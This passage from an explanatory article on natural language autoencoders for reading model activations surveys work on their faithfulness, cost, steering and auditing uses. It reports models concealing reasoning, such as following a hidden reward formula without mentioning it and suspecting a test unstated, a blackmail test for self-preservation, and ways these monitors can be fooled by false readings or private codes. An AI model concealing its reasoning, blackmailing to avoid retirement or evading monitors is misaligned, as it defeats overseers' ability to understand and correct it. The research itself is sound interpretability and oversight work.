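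The verbaliser could also score well without describing anything if it copied the passage word for word. Many training passages are too long to copy in full, because a reading has room for fewer than 500 tokens, but the verbaliser does sometimes quote sentences.

### What bias the summaries bring in

Claude writes its descriptions from the text and never sees the activation. The prompt asks for the features a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ends, and the researchers admit that this wording is leading. To limit the resulting bias, they used mostly web-style text for the warm start, because it has no assistant character whose private thoughts Claude might imagine. They did not study the remaining bias carefully, and the KL penalty probably helps preserve it by penalising the verbaliser for departing from how it wrote after the warm start.

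*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by tampering with Claude's descriptions. In one run, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed this sentence completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 iterations. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 iterations, 9 percent of the readings still mentioned the city, and after 200, only 0.6 percent did. The likely reason is that readings were limited to 150 tokens, and words that stay the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

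In a third run, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The NLA trained on them reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the control, although nearly all of its claims remained false. Claude had usually quoted the last token correctly even when it invented everything else, which may explain much of the score. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last token, reached 0.67.

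Training therefore removes material the reconstructor cannot use, but false statements can survive if they vary consistently with the activation. The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, and Anthropic's larger NLAs make far more accurate claims. Still, an auditor could not have told the two NLAs apart by their FVE.

The starting point for reinforcement learning also varies more than Anthropic's typical range suggests. An independent replication by ceselder, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, began at 0.53.

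| NLA | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, typical | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| ceselder, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| *How robust*, control | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| *How robust*, false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the warm-start figures seem to come from giving the reconstructor Claude's descriptions instead of the verbaliser's own readings, which would inflate them. Comparing models by FVE is risky even without this problem. Among Anthropic's own NLAs, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative the readings were.

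### Reading, editing and steering

The reconstructor turns any text into a vector, so an experimenter can edit a reading and put the resulting vector back into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that a smaller Claude model was already considering "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line.

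The procedure has four steps:

1. **Read.** Take the activation at the line break after "grab it" and have the verbaliser write a reading. It described a humorous verse for children and mentioned a rabbit again and again. It also quoted lines that appear nowhere in the prompt.
2. **Edit.** Change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and leave the rest alone.
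3. **Reconstruct both versions.** Subtract the vector for the original reading from the vector for the edited one. Parts of the text that are the same in both, including the false quotations, should largely cancel out.
4. **Steer.** Add the difference to the model's activation at the line break, at the layer the NLA was built for, and let the model write the second line.

With $\Delta=R_\theta(z_{\text{edited}})-R_\theta(z_{\text{original}})$, the last step is

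$$h' = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. At $\alpha=0.5$ and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared as a rhyme, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One completion was "a ferocious mouse".

Steering succeeded only about half the time. Some second lines were muddled; one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too imprecise. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited reading had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

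The experiment shows that the vector derived from the edit can influence a rhyme several words later. It provides weaker evidence that the original reading was right about the rabbit. The edited text contained "mouse", so the vector may simply have made "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had been planning.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took five readings at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting vectors. Steering with the average made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" would appear in the model's reply, so the vector can't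 have worked just by making either word more likely.

That is better evidence that the readings had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

An overseer could try the same thing on the planet question. If Mercury appeared in a reading as the marked option, she could replace the name with Jupiter, steer with the difference and see whether the answer changed to Jupiter. If it did, that would suggest that the mark matters. But the vector might also favour Jupiter for other reasons, so she would want to compare the result with that of an edit that mentions Jupiter without the mark.

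### What it costs

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took 1.5 days on sixteen H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle took about ten chip-hours, but for a model less than a third of the size.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens per activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer means generating five million tokens. A linear probe needs only one dot product per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for a full reading at transcripts of around 10,000 tokens, and consider it infeasible to run NLAs on every token while a frontier model is in training. An auditor with a long transcript therefore has to choose which tokens to read, and can miss a signal that appears only at the tokens they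 skip.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained on an original model also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Anthropic's researchers saw the same with Claude models but did not study it systematically. If this holds up, a company could train one NLA early in a model's development and keep using it on later versions.

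### Chalnev's independent version

While preparing its paper, the Anthropic group learned that Slava Chalnev had independently arrived at nearly the same design. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes his version, built on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. He first trained his verbaliser on about 50,000 examples of the kind used for activation oracles, rather than on Claude's descriptions. He then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four readings per activation and a limit of 128 tokens each. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction.

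The cosine similarity reached about 0.8. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$, so the error is about 0.4. With the variance of 0.90 from the earlier example, the FVE would be about 0.56.

As a check, Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their readings, and the nearest original was the right one 95.7 percent of the time. He drew little from this result because it mostly confirms that an activation can be turned into text and back. He thought the readings tended to be guesses about the surrounding text. The reconstructor is a version of the model under study, so the easiest way to make it produce a similar activation is to give it similar text. For example, a story about Alice giving apples to Bob produced a reading about Sarah giving away marbles.

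He also trained a separate checkpoint on text in several languages, because the English-only one was near chance at identifying a passage's language. The multilingual version got 78.5 percent right from the last token, while a linear probe on the same activations got 99.5 percent, so the readings often left out information that was in the activation.

### More layers and earlier positions

An ordinary NLA works on one activation from one layer, and what it finds can depend on the layer chosen. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), the latter also part of the original Anthropic group, tested several ways to widen the input. Their baseline was an NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, and they trained each main variant three times from different random starts.

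The first change came from a version of Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test. For six of the words, such as "snow" and "moon", the baseline named the word more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it an activation from an early layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24. Their multilayer NLA therefore receives 28 activations from the same token $t$,

$$(h_{8,t},\,h_{9,t},\,\dots,\,h_{35,t})$$

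and the reconstructor has to rebuild only $h_{24,t}$. This version did better on those six words and was more sensitive to concepts that the experimenters had injected at layer 12. The second result is no surprise, given that layer 12 was now part of the input. On the other tests it did about as well as the baseline or better.

A weakness of this setup is that the verbaliser can use all 28 layers but gets no reward for describing anything in layer 12 that doesn't help rebuild layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing also tried making the reconstructor rebuild five layers and saw no clear benefit.

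The second change brings in earlier parts of the text through attention pooling, which summarises all the preceding layer-24 activations in a single vector:

$$p_t=\sum_{s<t}a_s\,W_V h_{24,s},\qquad a_s=\operatorname{softmax}_s\big(\tau\cos(h_{24,t},\,W_K h_{24,s})\big)$$

The learned matrix $W_K$ transforms each earlier activation so that its direction can be compared with that of the current one. The softmax turns the similarities into weights, and the learned number $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best matches. The pooled vector $p_t$ is the weighted sum of the earlier activations after a second learned matrix, $W_V$, has transformed them. It becomes the 29th input to the verbaliser. Adding it helped with one test, identifying the historical period of a piece of prose, and made little difference to the others.

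A simpler alternative is to give the verbaliser the activations from 12 consecutive tokens. This produced a similar gain on historical periods, but the readings also started to copy the text. The longest run of tokens they shared with the passage averaged 11.2, up from 2.8 for the baseline. To see how much copying alone could achieve, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the passage. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so most of the score could be achieved without describing the activation.

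The third change makes long transcripts cheaper to cover. The multiscale NLA can take the average over a window of $w$ tokens at each layer:

$$\bar h^{(w)}_{\ell,t}=\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h_{\ell,t-i}}{\lVert h_{\ell,t-i}\rVert}$$

Dividing each activation by its length keeps a few very large activations from dominating the average. The reconstructor must rebuild the averaged layer-24 vector. In training, the window size $w$ was 1, as in the multilayer NLA, for three quarters of the examples and 4, 16, 64 or 256 for the rest. With 256-token windows, 40 readings would cover a 10,000-token transcript, but averaging can obscure a signal that lasts only a token or two. Bazzani and Mossing found that, with wide windows, the multiscale NLA recovered secret words and injected concepts better than the multilayer NLA. It also recovered secret words better from single tokens, which they could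 not explain.

They then combined the multilayer input and attention pooling with a short final phase that rewarded accurate claims. The combined version beat the baseline on most of their tests.

Every test improved during the first 100 training iterations, but two then got worse while the reconstruction reward kept rising. One was the test on historical periods, and the other measured whether a reading named a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without written working. Bazzani and Mossing think that such facts may contribute little to the reconstruction, so the verbaliser gradually replaces them with details that contribute more. Choosing the version with the highest FVE would therefore give a worse tool for these two tasks.

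One of their tests closely resembles the planet question. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option, then one with the square marking a wrong option. A judge model had to decide from a reading whether the square had caused the wrong answer. Neither the new designs nor training beyond the first 100 iterations improved the score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. If they are right, a better verbaliser would not help much, and the overseer would still have to remove the square and rerun the model.

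## How far the text can be trusted

An NLA can reach a perfect FVE with readings that are all false. Suppose four versions of the planet question differ only in the position of the black square, and each version produces a different activation:

| Square beside | Activation | Reading | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | $(1,0)$ | The mark is beside Jupiter | $(1,0)$ |
| Jupiter | $(0,1)$ | The mark is beside Mars | $(0,1)$ |
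| Mars | $(-1,0)$ | The mark is beside Mercury | $(-1,0)$ |
| Mercury | $(0,-1)$ | The mark is beside Earth | $(0,-1)$ |

Every reading is wrong, but they all differ, so the reconstructor can learn which vector goes with which sentence. The mean activation is zero. Always guessing it gives an error of 1, and the NLA's error is 0, so the FVE is $1-0/1=1$. Four true readings would get the same score. An overseer who relied on the false readings would look for the mark beside the wrong planet every time.

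A complete swap like this is unlikely in practice. The warm start uses mostly accurate descriptions, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of a language model, in which the word "Jupiter" already produces activations related to Jupiter. But the objective doesn't rule it out, and the NLA trained on Claude's deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE within 0.02 of the control's.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

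Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld base their criticism of NLAs on this gap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they separate the part of a reading that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. In their example, a reading claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

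An earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 tested an explanation by changing the model's internal features. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas first and then answer Austin. The researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered Sacramento. This experiment could have shown that the explanation was wrong. Reconstruction is a weaker test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first tells a reader why Texas matters to the answer.

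The steering experiments with edited readings partly answer this criticism, because changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word picked out something with a causal influence. They doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards, since the same steering could affect a representation of the instructions in the same way.

The distinction between describing an activation accurately and helping to reconstruct it is not sharp. If an activation encodes a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", mentioning the plan also helps to identify the activation, so reconstruction somewhat favours text that mentions it. But it favours words only for bringing the reconstructed vector closer to the original.

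Anthropic advises treating readings as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that auditors lack those means where they need them most, because nobody has an independent record of a production model's hidden goals. They propose splitting each reading into two fields, one for what identifies the activation and one for claims about its purpose. An auditor could test a claim about purpose with the editing and steering used in the rhyme experiment. If editing the claim doesn't change the vector, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If the vector does change, steering can show whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

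Chalnev's readings identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases, but they were clearly worse than a linear probe at naming a passage's language. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, he recommends training a probe whenever the question is known in advance.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a harder comparison. The NLA's own reconstructor turned competing texts into vectors, and the text whose vector better fitted the real activation won. Across 40 conversations, the right reading won all 320 comparisons with readings from other conversations. Against fluent texts that differed from it in a single false claim, it won only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons, which could be chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

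The second result may be a little too pessimistic. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own reading as true, but such readings contain many errors. When a claim was already false before it was altered, the reconstructor was comparing two false texts, which would move the result closer to 50 percent.

### How often the claims are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each reading into claims, checked them against the passage and graded how specific they were. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a reading might correctly give the Joseon dynasty as the subject but name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Most false claims were related to the passage in this way.

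The group also read the activations at the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the final reading were more likely to be true if they had already appeared in earlier readings. Repetition is therefore a useful guide for an auditor, but neighbouring activations have much in common, so mistakes can recur too.

The group deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim raised it more than removing an unrelated one. These are averages, and the effect on individual passages is too noisy to verify a single claim.

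Šekrst and Geld think the deletion test measures how close a claim is to the passage's content. In their view, true claims matter most because they are usually the closest, and related falsehoods come next. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which fits this account, since a reward for truth should have lowered it. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test gives no error rate for claims about what the model planned or believed.

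Other researchers have found higher and growing error rates. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the passage. They call the combined share of contradicted and unsupported claims the assertion risk. It ranged from 76 to 93 percent in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The share of false claims would be somewhat lower, because correct guesses that go beyond the passage also count as unsupported.

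When the group retrained NLAs for three open models, assertion risk and writing defects rose with FVE. An index averaging these measures correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. Lek and colleagues note that claims also became less plausible during training in the study with the Carthage sentences. Anthropic measured its flat rate on different models with a different judge, so the findings may not conflict.

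The readings still contained a lot of information. Another model that saw only the reading could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One example suggests how false claims can be informative. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading contained three invented names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the surnames sound a little like Grizzell, and anyone reading it would learn that the passage was about somebody's real name.

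In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the details in a reading affect the reconstruction. The test used readings from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing the readings did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that most of the reconstruction score comes from the general subject, and that many of the specific facts are not in the activation.

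### Private codes and copied text

The KL penalty discourages a private code but doesn't rule one out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the readings, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, all of which change the form but keep the meaning. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the text to make it coherent lowered the FVE substantially, as did cutting it to two or three sentences. Both of these changes remove information, so the larger drops don't prove that there was a code. They do suggest that contradictory claims, like the three invented names, help the reconstructor.

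Denamganaï had an uninvolved model reword the readings. The rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent of the way to another activation's reading, which is also evidence against a code in the exact wording.

These tests would miss the code in the table of four planets. Translating "The mark is beside Jupiter" into French keeps its meaning, so a reconstructor that has learned to treat the sentence as meaning "Earth" could go on doing so. Better evidence against such a swap is that the claims in Anthropic's readings generally agreed with sparse-autoencoder features found in the same activations, though this check is loose because the claims were often more specific than the features.

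Dingeto did find codes with false content, in small models trained on template stories and marketplace scenes where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. Changing a claim in the affected parts of the template made a difference in 53 to 89 percent of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23 percent with the replacement, while true claims kept their effect. One code used a fact that the model had not yet read, so the words could not have been describing anything in the activation. These are toy systems, and their results may not carry over to large NLAs, but the replacement test could detect the planet code.

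Text copied from the input is accurate, but it adds nothing to the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found quoted sentences in the readings, but these did not dominate. Bazzani and Mossing judged from their other tests that even the heavier copying by their 12-token version was not yet a major problem.

Answers based on a reconstruction of the nearby text are harder to detect than quotation, and they are already a problem with activation oracles. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle did fairly well at explaining why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought. But when the experimenters edited the text, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. Bauer and colleagues designed their new training questions partly to prevent this.

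### Does the verbaliser need the activation?

A reading is useful to someone who has the transcript only if it adds information they couldn't easily get from the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether the usual tests show that readings do this. They gave a model the original input text instead of the activation. On some of the tasks, descriptions of the activation seemed to add nothing to what the model could get from the text. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser can reveal anything private to the model under study.

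A verbaliser can also give right answers from its own knowledge. If an activation from the planet question encoded only the name Mercury, a verbaliser could still add that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun. The statement is true, and the model under study probably knows it, but the model may not have used that fact at that token. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that on topics Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mainly from its own pretraining knowledge. Li and colleagues tried using a Ministral model to verbalise activations from Llama 3, partly because a verbaliser with different knowledge might help separate what the activation encodes from what the verbaliser already knows, but they concluded that the approach needs more work.

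Even a verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model under study can produce text that comes from its own weights rather than the activation. In one of Anthropic's audits, the model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, and the verbaliser began as a copy of that model. When a reading mentioned the study, the name might have come from either source. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters to one who wants to know what the model was computing at one token.

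Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of the first objection. They expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all their tests of information content, so they use those tests only to compare NLAs with each other. They say the most worrying consequence of using a language model as the verbaliser is that it may infer more than the activation contains. In defence, they speculate that the verbaliser has less to infer from than a model that rereads the whole conversation, because it sees only a single activation.

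Bazzani and Mossing reply more directly. They chose three facts that a model might use for prediction but has little practice in stating: a blogger's age, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for each fact, once with the document and once with readings of its own activations from that document. The model did better with the readings than with the document under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

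The verbaliser never saw the documents, so the clues must have come through the activations. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading the documents themselves, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either kind of input. The readings revealed information that the small model could not report, but a stronger model could get more of it from the text. Some of the verbaliser's skill at naming such facts may also have come from its warm-start descriptions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote.

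The objection is hard to settle. Denamganaï points out that a monitor with access to activations can beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Test designers seldom know whether those claims are true. One exception is how a model would respond to a changed prompt, which they can check by running the model. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others that tested this. In it, several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predicted the response no better than the transcript alone.

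### Rewarding accurate claims

The simplest repair is to add accuracy to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 training iterations of their improved NLA. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the passage so far and four continuations that a model had written for it. It checked claims about the text against the passage and predictions against the continuations, then gave each reading a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The new reward was

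$$r' = r+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},\qquad \beta=0.0213$$

where $r$ is the usual reward for reconstruction. A reading with a score of 9 gains 0.0213, and one with a score of 1 loses as much. That may look tiny, but the group chose $\beta$ so that accuracy would account for about half of the variation in reward. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. The readings became less sensitive to concepts injected into the model, and the other tests showed no clear decline.

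When the group penalised false claims throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards, the baseline reading wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with continuous supervision described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is right but of little use. When the group applied the penalty only in the short final phase, a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

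This reward doesn't cover the claims that matter most for oversight, those about the model's inner state. The judge couldn't check them, so it was instructed to neither credit nor penalise them. Training might still make the NLA's statements about inner state more cautious, but its output could equally continue to include made-up motives while becoming more accurate on checkable facts such as university names.

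### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to output a single best guess. A reading usually fits many possible activations, and the guess that minimises squared error depends only on their mean.

An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows what this loses. Suppose one reading leaves −1 and 1 as equally likely values, and a second leaves −2, 0 and 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. If the real value is 1, only the first reading allows it. But the best single guess is 0 in both cases, so both readings get a squared error of 1 and the same reward.

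Real NLAs work with vectors of length 1, and for these the group shows that

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Here $H$ is an activation compatible with the reading $z$, $u$ is the reconstructor's guess, and $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the compatible activations. If an activation could point up, down, left or right, a reading that narrows this to left or right is informative. But the mean is zero both with and without the reading, so the best possible error stays at 2.

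Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the reading, and asks it to work out what the noise was. The noisy copy is

$$x=a\,h+b\,\epsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. In the example with single numbers, let $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, and suppose the noise happens to be 0. The reconstructor then sees 0.8. With the first reading, its best estimate of the original value is 0.94, so the squared error is 0.003. With the second, the best estimate is 0.29 and the error 0.51. The two readings now get different rewards.

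The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda=\log(a^2/b^2)$ measures how strong the activation is relative to the noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Most of the useful feedback comes from intermediate noise levels, because the reading hardly matters when the copy is almost clean, and the reconstructor goes back to predicting the mean when the copy is almost pure noise.

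The group trained the ordinary NLAs that it compared with Flow-NLA. Classification measures how accurately a judge answers questions about the passage from the reading alone, and defects are the number of writing faults per reading.

| Model and method | Classification | Assertion risk | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
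| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims at about the same accuracy, but even in its best result, three in five claims are unsupported. Lek and colleagues say that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new objective. During training, assertion risk mostly stayed near its level after the warm start or fell slightly below it, so the method largely prevents reinforcement learning from raising that risk. The reward still has no term for truth. Readings that swapped the names of four planets would pass this test too, because each false reading would still fit only one activation.

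### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto leaves the verbaliser's training alone and changes the model under study. During that model's training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model has to help them succeed:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, the second is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Dingeto calls the method RECAP. Because a classifier and the model could adapt to each other in a way specific to that pair, all the tests use new probes that had no part in the training.

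After the repair in the toy scenarios, new probes recovered the chosen facts every time, a new verbaliser stated them correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. The repair raised next-token loss by only 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto trained it to keep selected words from the recent text readable in its activations. Of the words a new verbaliser then stated, 44 percent were correct, compared with 6 percent for a control model. The verbaliser still left out most of the words that were present. At the same recall, a probe on the same activations was right about 80 percent of the time, and changes to the reconstructor did not bring the verbaliser up to that level.

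The probe was more useful as a check on the verbaliser. It separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in a reading with the false one that harmed the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 percent of the reconstruction penalty for a false word. The control's AUC fell to 0.508, but the probe's was still 0.952 because the adversary could edit the text but not the activation.

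All of this applies only to facts that somebody chose in advance. For other words, the probe on the RECAP model did no better than the control. The developer also has to train the model with the method and keep using it during later fine-tuning, since the effect fades within a few hundred steps without it. The model may make little use of the chosen facts, because its behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered the activations that carried them.

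## What readings have shown that the written reasoning did not say

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him to stay in service. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But a reading from the same response contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

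If the reading is right, the run is poor evidence of how the model would treat a real engineer. But nobody can directly check what the model believed, and the verbaliser's remark could have no basis in the activations. A reading like this is much stronger evidence when somebody has checked it another way, for instance by changing the prompt or by finding the training data behind a behaviour.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

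Evaluation awareness is a model's internal estimate that someone is testing it. To measure it in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA write a reading for each. A grader model judged whether each reading referred to a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one did. A separate grader checked whether the model had mentioned a test in its own text.

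Grading the readings was difficult because a reading can describe an exam question without implying that the model suspects an exam. For SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

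The group ran this on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5 percent on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic gives two of the figures in its summary, 26 percent of problems on SWE-bench Verified and 16 percent on a test of whether the model does damage while coding, such as deleting important files.

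For comparison, the group took transcripts from ordinary use. The readings flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions (4 percent) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let the company train on, the rate was below 1 percent.

With only 50 sessions, the 95 percent confidence interval for that 4 percent rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing from a rate of 6 percent on an evaluation, whereas 26 percent is hard to attribute to noise. The two flagged sessions also suggest that the measure can give false positives when a reading mentions evaluations only because the user is talking about them.

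Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions with each other. They warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time. The rate also depends on how many tokens they sample, since one reading in 50 is enough to flag a transcript.

### Changing what the model should believe

The group had no record of what the model believed, so they tested the readings by trying to change that belief and seeing whether the readings changed with it.

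The researchers first steered Opus 4.6 using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing and its activations on a matched control prompt. They added this difference to the residual stream at every layer, or subtracted it, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation length. On all six evaluations, adding it raised test awareness in the readings and subtracting it lowered test awareness. This held even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions where the model's text never mentioned a test.

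They also reanalysed runs on nine alignment evaluations in which researchers had subtracted the same kind of vector at increasing strengths. In six of the nine, the readings and the text showed almost no awareness even before the subtraction. In the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced the awareness in both the readings and the text.

The steering test is partly circular. The researchers take a vector from a prompt about testing, add it to an activation, and then have the verbaliser read that activation, so a verbaliser that only recognised the topic of testing would also pass.

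Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem, because it adds nothing directly to the activations. Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question listed measurements of an unknown compound and four lettered options. In the new version, a chemist who had just made the compound in the lab asked which of four candidates it was. Awareness in the readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

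But a rewrite also makes the prompt look less like an exam. If the activation encoded only the layout of a GPQA question, and the verbaliser supplied the word "benchmark" from its own knowledge, the readings would still mention tests less often after the rewrite. The group tried to limit this through the grader's instructions, but the experiments don't fully establish whether mentions of tests come from the model's suspicion or the verbaliser's own knowledge.

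Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes fewer resources, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two drawbacks. The model could combine clues that it had not put together while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. They accept that linear probes might avoid both problems.

Probes give similar results for a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, compares real coding sessions by Anthropic employees with simulated sessions based on real ones. About 30 percent of the simulated sessions scored no higher for evaluation awareness than the median real session. If the probes scored both kinds alike, the figure would be 50 percent.

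### Where the readings found less than the text

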